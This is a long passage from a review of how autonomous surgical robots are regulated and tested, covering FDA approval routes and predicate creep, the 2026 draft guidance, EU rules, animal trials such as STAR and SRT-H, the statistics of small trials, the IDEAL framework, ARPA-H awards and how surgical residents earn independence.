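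More recently, the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's Ottava through De Novo in July 2026. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) shows a surgeon controlling it from a console, much as with da Vinci. Its arms are built into the operating table instead of standing on a separate cart, which may be part of why Johnson & Johnson did not simply name da Vinci as a predicate. Extra autonomy can hardly be the reason. Two other console-controlled robots, Hugo and Versius Plus, received FDA clearance only seven months earlier, as Alexander (2025) reports in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*.

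For premarket approval, the maker must show that its device is safe and effective using evidence from the device itself, rather than relying on its similarity to another product. This usually requires a clinical trial. On any route, if the device poses a significant risk to the people in a trial, the maker first needs an investigational device exemption (IDE), which is the FDA's permission to test an unauthorized device on patients under controlled conditions. A separate humanitarian exemption covers devices that treat fewer than 8,000 people a year in the United States, and requires the maker to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

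### The routes that 49 robots took

Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues identified, 44 (90%) came through 510(k) and five (10%) through De Novo. Only 19 (39%) had accompanying clinical testing data. Sorting the robots by autonomy on their LASR scale gives a less expected picture:

| LASR level | 510(k) | De Novo | With clinical testing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 13 of 42 (31%) |
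| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| All | 44 | 5 | 19 of 49 (39%) |

The FDA does not reserve its easier route, comparison with a predicate, for robots with little autonomy. The three most autonomous robots all reached the market that way, and four of the five De Novo robots are at Level 1.

Clinical evidence follows autonomy more closely. Six of the seven robots above Level 1 had clinical data, compared with fewer than a third of the others. With only seven robots, the difference could easily have another cause. TSolution One mills bone and AquaBeam removes prostate tissue, so a reviewer might want patient data for either one whether a surgeon or software guided it. The figures also don't show how large or well designed the studies were. Still, they suggest that the amount of scrutiny varies within the 510(k) process. The FDA can consider a trial as part of its review,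 as it did for TSolution One's knee application.

The files may not always describe the features that matter. Lee and colleagues found two robots with machine learning in their FDA submissions, and three more whose makers advertised it on their websites but whose FDA summaries didn't mention it. One of the three was ARTAS iX, the hair-harvesting robot at Level 3. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. The public summaries are much shorter than the full applications, so the FDA may have known about the features. But an outsider checking the summaries to see how a robot differed from its predicate would have missed them.

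### How small differences add up

A 510(k) review compares each robot with its predicate, which may have had a predicate of its own. If device B is close enough to A, and C is close enough to B, C can enter the market without anyone comparing it with A. After twenty years of this, the latest device may have little in common with the first. This is called predicate creep, and Lee and colleagues warn that it could lead to the sudden arrival of very complex devices.

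The bone mills are one such line. The FDA cleared Robodoc for hip replacement in 2008 and first cleared its successor, TSolution One, in 2015, also for hips. That hip version then became the predicate for the 2019 knee version, which prepares two bones instead of one. The range of operations gradually expanded, and the knee version has new planning software, but it cuts bone by itself, as Robodoc did.

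Camera control is a better example of gradually increasing autonomy. In 1993, the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, an arm that positioned the endoscope, the camera inside the patient's body. According to Lee and colleagues, AESOP's moderate-risk classification set the precedent for later surgical robots, and early robots like it made no decisions of their own. Senhance, cleared in 2017, can control its camera automatically. Moon Surgical's Maestro goes further. Agler reports that its software has been trained to recognize surgical instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture. Judging by its application number, Maestro also went through the 510(k) process.

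These three robots are milestones, not a documented chain in which each maker named the previous one. Over about thirty years, the job of holding the camera passed from an arm with no judgement to a learned program, while the regulatory route stayed the same. That may well be reasonable, because although a badly aimed camera is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, the surgeon can see at once that the picture is wrong. The worry is that the same method of comparison would apply if the learned program controlled a blade.

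### A disputed step: mastectomy

In December 2025 the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy, in which the surgeon removes the breast tissue but leaves the nipple in place. The agency's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) had warned doctors and patients that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots for mastectomy, or for preventing or treating breast cancer.

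Northeastern University School of Law's *Citizen Petition* (2026), from the campaign group Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, asks the FDA to withdraw the new indication. The FDA had required Intuitive to run a trial under an IDE comparing the robot with open surgery, and the petitioners object mainly that the agency cleared the robot for the operation before follow-up of the trial's patients had ended. They say the clearance relied on bench and cadaver tests and on short-term results. Those can show whether the surgeon had to abandon the robot or whether complications followed, but not whether the cancer came back years later. The petitioners add that makers will have less reason to finish long trials if they can start selling partway through.

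The opposing argument treats the robot as a tool. The surgeon directs everything the da Vinci SP does here, so if the surgeon removes the same tissue, the cancer should behave the same way. Shapiro and Mullen objected similarly to the 2021 warning, arguing that the FDA was holding an instrument responsible for long-term results. This is plausible, but it is an assumption that the trial could test, since a surgeon working through a smaller opening might leave more tissue behind without noticing.

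The FDA cleared the robot for a procedure, mastectomy, rather than for a disease, which is consistent with its statement that it has never authorized a robot specifically for cancer. But people have mastectomies almost entirely to treat or prevent cancer, so the distinction will mean little to a patient. If stepwise approval means waiting for the evidence from one step before taking the next, the petitioners have identified a real exception, though it involved a robot with almost no autonomy.

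### The case for premarket approval

Robots at LASR's Levels 2 and 3 have fitted into the moderate-risk class because a surgeon reviews the machine's proposals and decides whether to go ahead. The surgeon is in effect one of the controls that keep the risk moderate. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots, and they report speculation that the FDA will put Levels 4 and 5 in the high-risk class, which would require premarket approval.

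Agler's list of the risks of autonomy helps explain why a surgical robot could move out of the moderate-risk class even if its cuts were just as accurate. The machine may carry out a mistake before anybody can interrupt it. A surgeon with less to do may lose track of the patient's condition, or trust the machine over their own correct judgement. Each of these makes the surgeon less effective as a safeguard. Comparing the robot with an older predicate device would also be of limited use, because that device's safety record would include cases where a surgeon noticed and corrected a problem.

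The objection is that premarket approval (PMA) is slow and expensive. In the industry survey that Yang and colleagues cited, bringing a device to market cost about three times as much through a PMA as through a 510(k). The survey's figures date from 2010, and inflation alone would make them considerably higher today. They include the cost of development as well as regulation. High-risk devices tend to be harder to develop, so some of the difference would remain even if the two routes were identical. The threefold gap is therefore only a rough indication of how much stricter review adds to the cost.

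Lee and colleagues expect the burden to fall unevenly. The few large companies that dominate surgical robotics could pay for the trials, while smaller ones might give up. Specialties with few patients could fall further behind because makers would have fewer sales to cover their costs.

As a middle course, they also suggest that the FDA keep the 510(k) route but use autonomy levels to decide what counts as substantially equivalent. The maker of a robot that chooses its own plan would then need clinical evidence to rely on a predicate that only follows a plan. This would address predicate creep more directly than a new risk class, but it would also give makers a reason to dispute levels, which experts already assign inconsistently.

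All of these reforms depend on measuring the right things. SAGES (2025), a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that developers often validate medical AI with measures that correlate poorly with patient outcomes. For example, a trial that reported only whether a robot placed each stitch within a millimetre of its target would not show whether the join leaked a week later. SAGES also wants evaluators to examine a robot's mechanical parts and software together.

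### The FDA's draft guidance

Until 2026, makers had to work out what the FDA wanted largely from earlier decisions and conversations with the agency. The FDA listed *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and published a draft in late September. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), by Medmarc, which insures device companies, says the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, more than thirty years after the first robotic operations. Such guidance sets out what the agency would like to see from makers but, unlike a regulation, does not bind them.

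The 50-page draft covers applications for permission to sell surgical robots. Kelly lists the topics, which include how stable the system is, how long it takes to respond to the surgeon, how precisely it positions and moves instruments, and how well the surgeon can see. Makers should also address software, wireless connections, cybersecurity, sterilization, clinical data, labelling and training. Most of this concerns whether the robot does what the surgeon wants. For instance, a delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument matters much more in teleoperation than in a robot that plans and makes the movement itself.

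The FDA's draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, where the surgeon's console is outside the operating room, at any distance. Medmarc notes that the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may also be relevant to the excluded systems.

It isn't clear whether this description covers a bone mill such as TSolution One. A surgeon supervises the robot throughout, which suggests that it does, but nobody teleoperates the robot while it cuts. The FDA could resolve this in the final version by saying which functions make a robot autonomous. Otherwise, two makers of similar machines might reasonably disagree about whether the guidance applies to them.

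Commenters mostly wanted other changes. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. In a letter submitted on 23 November, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade body for device makers, mainly asked for guidance that is more "risk based" and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service.

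If the evidence required depended on a robot's risk, makers of simple camera holders would have to submit less, and makers of robots that cut on their own would presumably have to submit more. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are again among the FDA's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

### The December workshop

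The FDA took up the excluded robots separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited makers, clinicians, patients and others to discuss their experiences and how to weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc's preview of the agenda also lists terminology, technical questions and considerations for future policy, including for robots still in development. The FDA was therefore still working out what to call these robots and how to evaluate them.

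RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the discussion focused mainly on safety and the promise of the new capabilities. The FDA has now authorized more than 50 robotic systems, and RAPS quotes a statement that the autonomous capabilities of such devices have been "accelerated by developments in multiple fields". The workshop was held to collect views and did not create a new approval route, but it shows that, as of early December 2026, the FDA considers the evaluation of autonomous robots unfinished.

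Agler's presentation in August gives a better idea of what the agency might ask for. It lists studies of how people use the device, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, tests of precision, and validation of the algorithm. The maker would match these to the risks that autonomy introduced. For example, a study of surgeons supervising the robot through a long operation might address the risk that they stop paying attention, but a test of cutting accuracy would not. Makers already use most of these methods. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough when the surgeon can no longer be relied on to rescue the patient.

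### Europe's two sets of rules

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices take their evidence to a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to check products. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III in order of increasing risk. It requires a clinical evaluation for every device, though this can draw on existing data about an equivalent product. If the maker of a class III device wants to rely on a competitor's device instead of running its own clinical investigation, it needs a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's technical files. In the United States, a maker can name a competitor's robot as a predicate without such a contract.

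Rule 22 of the European classification rules comes close to regulating autonomy. It puts a therapeutic device in class III if the device has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment according to measurements of the patient, and automated external defibrillators, which determine whether to deliver a shock. A teleoperated robot would not meet this description, and a bone mill probably wouldn't either, because the surgeon settles the plan from a scan beforehand. A robot that identified a tumour during the operation and selected what to remove might well meet it.

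Under the EU's AI Act, AI that forms part of a medical device counts as high-risk if the device already needs a check by a notified body. The maker then has further duties, such as managing the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, this oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. But whether the duties apply at all depends on the class of the device, not on its autonomy. Software that only highlights a suspicious patch on a scan could meet the Act's definition of AI, while a bone mill that only follows fixed instructions might not.

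*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed the deadlines for makers' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. During the delay, a robot with AI in it must still satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

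### Whether autonomy has changed the route

No surgical robot in the published counts had to take a stricter US regulatory route because it was more autonomous. The FDA treated all the robots Lee and colleagues studied as moderate-risk, from arms that copy the surgeon's hand movements to a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches. However, their search could have missed robots with premarket approval, the stricter route, because two of the three databases cover only 510(k) and De Novo decisions. Such robots could have appeared only in the third, a general device register.

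Some highly autonomous devices outside that count, such as pacemakers, do need premarket approval. But a pacemaker would be a high-risk device at any level of autonomy, because it is an implant that keeps the patient alive.

FDA officials do say that autonomy could change the route. Agler warns makers that adding it may alter a device's classification, so a moderate-risk product could then need a PMA. The agency has also begun to treat independence as part of risk in a neighbouring field, devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. The discussion paper proposes a grid with two axes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes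 as how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

Such a grid would classify the hair harvester and the prostate cutter more sensibly than an autonomy level alone. But it is only a proposal, and the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. A maker whose device fell in the most worrying corner of the grid might therefore not know which application to submit.

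The approval route may also influence how companies design their robots. A company that builds in a step where the surgeon approves the plan can more easily argue that its robot resembles an earlier one, and so avoid the cost of a PMA. Nobody has published figures on how often companies design robots for this reason. If they do it often, robots above Level 3 are missing partly because companies built what they thought they could get through a 510(k), and the FDA has rarely had to decide whether an autonomous robot should take a harder route.

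## Trials of autonomous surgery, from tissue to patients

The FDA has had few autonomous surgical robots to classify, partly because most such robots have never operated on a person. Researchers usually test a robot in a simulator, then on synthetic tissue, animal organs and living animals, before surgeons try it on a few patients. Robots that cut bone according to a plan have completed all these stages, but robots that work out their own movements in soft tissue have generally got no further than living animals.

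### What each stage can reveal

A surgical robot's failures do the least harm in a simulator. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator that uses a learned model to predict what would happen if a given program controlled the instruments. For the first clip in a gallbladder removal, an attempt succeeds only if the robot closes the clip around the correct tube and the clip stays there when the applier opens. If the simulator produces something physically impossible that affects the result, the attempt counts as a failure. This rule deals with obvious errors, but simulated tissue might still stretch slightly too easily without anyone noticing.

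Silicone models add real instruments, with friction and slack in their cables, but the models are all much the same. Organs from dead animals vary in shape, slip and tear, but they don't bleed or move. In a living body, each breath shifts nearby organs and the gut keeps contracting. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* adds that different organs can have similar textures, which makes it harder for software to tell them apart. Living animals also let researchers see what happens after surgery, such as whether a bowel join leaks two days later.

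Laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, while patients may have tumours, inflammation or scars. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) point out in *At the cutting edge* that even routine operations bring unexpected findings that can change what the surgeon needs to do. No stage before trials in patients tests well how a robot handles such findings.

Results are hard to compare between stages or laboratories because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Nagy and Haidegger found that many use the success rate, which is easy to record but doesn't measure how well the robot carried out the task. A robot that bruised the liver before placing a clip correctly would still count as successful.

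### STAR: joining pieces of bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches two ends of bowel together, was the first well-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery in a living animal. In experiments in 2016, STAR outperformed human surgeons on several tasks, both on removed tissue and in a living animal, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. But the live operation required a large incision and a lot of human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

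By 2022 the robot could work through small incisions, and its developers tested it in four live pigs. Khanna and colleagues explain that one arm held the stitching tool and another held two cameras. Near-infrared markers on the bowel helped a neural network track the tissue and find where the stitches should go. The robot timed its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helped it pull the thread to the right tension. The surgeon chose from a set of stitching plans and could modify them.

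STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did and caught a more consistent amount of tissue in each, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But in live tests after the 2016 study, it placed only 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. Both results can be true because the robot could correct a stitch before finishing it, though a repeated attempt may leave an extra hole in the bowel. Even spacing matters to a patient mainly if it prevents leaks, and four pigs are too few to show whether it does.

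### SRT-H: clipping and cutting in the gallbladder

STAR depended on marked tissue and a plan fixed in advance. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a da Vinci robot to imitate people. They automated the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips the duct and the artery and cuts each between the clips.

The system has two learned programs. Every three seconds, the first processes recent endoscope images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. To teach the robot to recover from mistakes, the researchers deliberately put it in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to get out of them.

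They then tested it on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 steps on each one without anybody steering it, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once in one attempt and overshooting its target in another. The robot corrected both mistakes. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the first program identified the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time, so the robot's ability to try again probably mattered a lot.

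The researchers also made a preliminary comparison between the robot and an expert surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly and took a shorter path, but was nearly 41% slower. The researchers had modified the instruments to close without clipping or cutting so that both could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured movement but not the quality of the finished operation.

All eight gallbladders came from dead pigs. In one demonstration the team added red dye to look like blood, and the robot coped with the change in colour. But unlike real bleeding, dye doesn't keep welling up and hiding the vessel the robot has to clip. The robot also didn't separate the gallbladder from the liver. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*, Borgioli and colleagues (2025) automated that step on pig livers outside the body, with one arm stretching the gallbladder while the other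 cut along the boundary.

### How much eight successes prove

The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be high. If it fails with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 31% for eight attempts. A robot that failed in three of every ten operations would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty.

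| Attempts, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After more than about 30 operations with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of operations. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 operations with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

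Counting SRT-H's individual steps does not strengthen this evidence. SRT-H completed 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 steps in total. If each step is treated as a separate trial, the highest failure rate compatible with these results is 2.2% per step. But an operation needs all 17 steps to succeed, and a 2.2% chance of failure at each step gives a 31% chance of failure for the whole sequence, the same as before. Long operations are hard to automate for the same reason. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 17 steps in a row only 84% of the time.

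Small trials are good at detecting common failures. A robot that fails half the time has a 99.6% chance of failing at least once in eight attempts, so eight successes are strong evidence that SRT-H is better than that. Researchers need this evidence before they spend money on a larger study or risk an animal's life. But eight successes can't show that a robot is safe enough for patients, because surgeons worry about injuries that occur in a small fraction of operations.

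Requiring a very large trial to have no failures also sets a harsh test. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 operations without a failure, and even one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of failing the test. Regulators usually rely on smaller trials and continue to collect data after a device is on sale, so some patients will be the first to experience the rare failures.

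The calculation also assumes that the robot and the conditions stay the same. Eight successes on pig organs in one laboratory don't put any limit on the failure rate in people. If developers change the software after the fourth attempt, they have tested two versions of the robot four times each.

*EndoRSI* (2026) shows how quickly this could become a problem. An AI coding agent uses the results of earlier trials to revise the program that controls an endoscopic robot. The agent has no live connection to the camera, the motors or the emergency stop. The researchers authorize each version before it runs on the physical robot and keep it fixed during each trial, so they know which version produced which result. But the latest version may have run only a few times, and the successes of earlier versions are evidence for it only if the revisions did no harm.

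### From a simulator to live rabbits

The appendix-removal study from September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further than SRT-H because the robot operated on live animals and cut tissue with electric current. Its developers, in Seoul, think theirs was the first learned policy to do this in a living animal. They also described the earlier stages in detail, including what each one revealed.

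The Seoul team compared 31 versions of the policy in the simulator, with 16 attempts each. The best version lifted the appendix and closed the second instrument on it, without pushing dangerously hard, in 81% of attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 93%. Developers often judge such policies by how closely their predicted movements match recordings of a surgeon, but this measure proved misleading in the simulator. When the team retrained more of the network that processes the images, the match improved, but dangerous pushes rose from 6% of attempts to 69%.

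The chosen version then controlled a real robot on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes in total and never pushed too hard. But the policy relied on a second program to identify the phase of the operation, and on the cadaver this program typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. A surgeon therefore indicated the phase in the live animals. During those operations, the program identified the same phase as the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

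Before the live operations, the researchers also retrained the policy from scratch on 849 recordings of a surgeon working on four other live rabbits. Starting from the cadaver-trained version instead made no difference to whether the policy passed their acceptance tests, so training on dead tissue seems to have been of little use once they had enough recordings from living animals.

The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, the safety software stopped it because the surgeon had handed over control with one arm in an awkward position, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation. The researchers attribute the failure to the robot's controller and not to the policy. That distinction helps engineers fix the fault, but a patient would need the whole system to work. With one failure in four, the true failure rate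 could be as high as 75%. Leaving out the fourth rabbit lowers that only to 63%, but leaving failed handovers out of a large trial could hide a serious problem, as would leaving out the abandoned knee operations.

In July 2026, ABC News reported that humanoid robots had performed two operations on live pigs (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Surgeons controlled the robots throughout (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026), so the operations had little to do with autonomy.

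### The first patients

A maker that wants to try a risky new robot on patients in the United States needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) from the FDA and the approval of an ethics board. The IDE application has to include the results of earlier laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the study. The FDA has 30 days to respond.

The first study is often an early feasibility study. According to the FDA's 2013 guidance, this usually involves fewer than ten patients, and the maker may still be changing the design. If the results are good, a larger feasibility study may follow, and then a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for selling the device. The FDA can also approve a single study in stages, letting the maker treat some of the patients while collecting further data.

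Staged approval under an IDE is probably the closest US regulation comes to graduated autonomy, although the FDA designed it to limit how many patients are exposed to an unproven device. A maker could also use it to increase a robot's independence in steps, though the IDE rules don't require this. For example, a surgeon could approve every stitch for the first five patients and only the overall plan for the next five.

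Most autonomous robots that have reached patients work on bone or teeth. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that planned the position, angle and depth of implants from a scan. The robot then drilled the jawbone and placed the implants while an infrared camera tracked small movements of the patient's head.

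AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate, shows that a robot can also cut soft tissue by itself in people if a surgeon maps the area first. In the WATER trial, published in 2018, researchers randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue with an electric loop. Six months later, symptoms had improved about equally in both groups.

Random assignment is important because surgeons choose their patients. Nagy and Haidegger give the example of an expert whose patients die more often than a beginner's because the expert accepts sicker people. A new robot is likely to get easier cases too, since few surgeons would try it first on their most difficult one. Without a comparison between similar patients, its early results could make it look better than it is.

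### The IDEAL framework

An IDE governs whether a study may go ahead, but researchers still have to decide what kind of study to do next. The best-known guidance on this in surgery is the IDEAL framework, which McCulloch and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2009. Its stages are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. A later version for devices added a preclinical stage.

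| Stage | Patients | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | None | Test the device in simulators, on the bench and in animals. |
| 1: Idea | One or a few | Use it on a person for the first time and report the result, good or bad. |
| 2a: Development | Usually dozens | Refine the device and the technique. Report every case in order, with each change and the reason for it. |
| 2b: Exploration | Often hundreds | Bring in more surgeons, measure how long they take to learn, and agree on whom to treat and what to measure. |
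| 3: Assessment | Often hundreds | Compare it with the best current treatment, preferably in a randomized trial. |
| 4: Long-term study | As many as possible | Use registries to find rare and late harms. |

STAR, SRT-H and the rabbit study are all at Stage 0, while AquaBeam has completed Stage 3. Stage 2a suits learned robots particularly well because developers will keep changing the software, and a record of every case and change lets readers see how many operations the current version has done.

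Marcus and colleagues adapted the framework to robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (2024). They group the stages into development, comparative evaluation and long-term monitoring. They also want researchers to study not only the patient's result but also how well the surgical team works with the robot, how surgeons learn to use it, what it costs and what patients think of it. Like Nagy and Haidegger, they conclude that the field still needs standard measures.

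IDEAL is voluntary, and a maker can get permission to sell a robot without completing it. Fewer than half of the robots that Lee and colleagues studied had any clinical testing data in their FDA records, so many probably went on sale before anyone had done a Stage 3 trial. The framework also has no criteria for when a robot should gain more autonomy. Its stages describe how much researchers know about a treatment, and a robot could pass through all of them at the same level of autonomy.

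### ARPA-H's awards for stroke robots and microrobots

The largest recent public investment in autonomous surgery comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds risky medical research. In August 2026 ARPA-H announced awards to seven teams, worth up to $175.3 million over five years. The programme aims to develop robots that can perform entire procedures "without direct human input".

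Four of the teams, led by Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego, will build robots for thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. Magnendo's robot will move a magnet outside the body to steer a wire inside it, while the San Diego team is developing a soft robot that extends itself through the blood vessels. A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will build a simulator for testing all four robots and make its data and software public.

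The other two teams are making microrobots. Stanford will receive up to $27.2 million for M3bot, an untethered magnetic device that travels through an artery to break up and remove a clot (Stanford, 2026). A team at the University of California, Berkeley, is building a crawling robot, about the size of a small pen cap, to take tissue samples from the sinuses and relieve pressure in the brain.

The teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. A team could therefore meet every milestone by 2031 without treating a patient, and its robot would still be at Stage 0 of IDEAL. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics*, also notes that the company cannot promise that its system will ever be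 available.

The case for the programme is that most patients who need a thrombectomy don't get one. ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* estimates that 335,000 Americans a year are eligible, that 12% of them have the procedure, and that more than half of the population lives over an hour from a hospital that offers it. For someone who would otherwise go untreated, a robot that is worse than a specialist could still be much better than nothing. That would justify accepting a higher failure rate than for gallbladder removal, which most patients can get from a competent surgeon nearby.

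But this argument applies only to patients who have no better option. A local hospital with a robot might stop transferring patients who could have reached a specialist in time, so a fair trial would compare treatment by the robot with a prompt transfer. It might also have to compare it with treatment by a specialist operating a local robot remotely. Yang, Kang and colleagues report that a doctor has already treated patients' heart arteries this way from about 20 miles away, though robotic thrombectomy is less advanced. If remote control also works for strokes, an autonomous robot would have to do at least as well as a remote specialist, or be available when no specialist is.

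## Surgeon training, hospital privileges and supervision

After a robot succeeds in trials and receives FDA authorization, a hospital must still decide whether to use it and which surgeons to trust with it. Clinicians control both decisions because the FDA does not regulate medical practice. They also have long experience granting independence gradually, since every surgeon starts as a trainee who may do very little alone.

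### How a trainee earns independence

General surgery residents in the United States train for five years. Since July 2023, their programmes have assessed them through entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which the American Board of Surgery defines as units of work that someone can directly observe. One EPA is managing gallbladder disease. After watching a resident do part of this work, a senior surgeon rates the resident's readiness for independence at one of four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision or practice ready.

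The American Board of Surgery (2023) ties the levels to specific behaviours. For gallbladder surgery, these include performing the operation in essentially all patients and recognizing when to depart from the original plan.

A resident earns independence separately for each activity. *The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 186,242 ratings of 9,966 residents. By the second year of training, more than half of the residents averaged at least "indirect supervision" when operating on soft tissue infections. For appendicitis and gallbladder disease this took until the third year, and for colon disease until the fourth. Progress also varied a lot between residents. In the third year, only 52.5% had reached that level for gallbladder surgery.

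Programmes have taken up the ratings unevenly. According to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025), some submitted a single assessment in the first year and one submitted 1,525. Programmes submitted 10,770 assessments for gallbladder disease but only 131 for severe pancreatitis. A supervisor deciding whether to trust a resident with a rare condition may therefore have very few assessments to rely on.

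The Zwisch scale records how much help the senior surgeon gave during an operation, whereas EPA ratings record what the resident is ready for. The scale runs from "show and tell", where the senior surgeon operates and explains, through "active help" and "passive help" to "supervision only". *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration* describes how surgeons enter the rating in a phone app after the operation, along with separate ratings of the resident's performance and the difficulty of the case.

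The best-known study using the scale collected 8,526 ratings of 522 residents in 2015 and 2016, according to MDedge, a medical news service. *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* reports that residents worked with "passive help" or "supervision only" in 15.1% of operations in their first year and 65.7% in their last. But in the final six months, only a third of the ratings for the most common core operations were "supervision only".

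Good performance does not reliably bring independence. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a study of cancer operations in which trainees who performed at a practice-ready level or better were given the lowest level of supervision in fewer than 25% of cases. It lists the legal rules on supervising residents as one barrier. It also cites a 2013 survey in which 43% of the directors of advanced training programmes doubted that new arrivals could safely do 30 minutes of a basic operation alone.

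After residency, a surgeon may operate with no senior colleague in the room. Many surgeons therefore get their biggest increase in independence on the day they graduate, after relatively little practice working alone.

### Whether the ratings predict safe practice

Residents who started under the EPA system in 2023 have not yet finished their five years of training, so the evidence on how residents perform afterwards comes from an older system, the Milestones. Programmes have had to report Milestones ratings since 2013. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, and a 4 means the resident is ready for unsupervised practice.

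*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,213 operations to repair a bulging aorta from inside the vessel, performed by 327 vascular surgeons in their first years of practice. Of these operations, 9.5% led to a major complication. Among surgeons from programmes with an average rating of 3.5, those rated one point lower had twice the odds of a major complication. In programmes with averages of 3.75 or more, the association was not statistically significant.

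One point is also a very large difference, because surgeons' ratings typically differed from their programme's average by about a third of a point (standard deviation 0.34). If the relationship holds at that scale, a surgeon rated one standard deviation lower would have about 27% higher odds of a major complication, but only in programmes that rated strictly.

Smith and colleagues cite one earlier study of Medicare claims that found no link between Milestones ratings and patient outcomes. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted patients' later opinions of their primary care doctors, but those opinions are a different outcome from complications.

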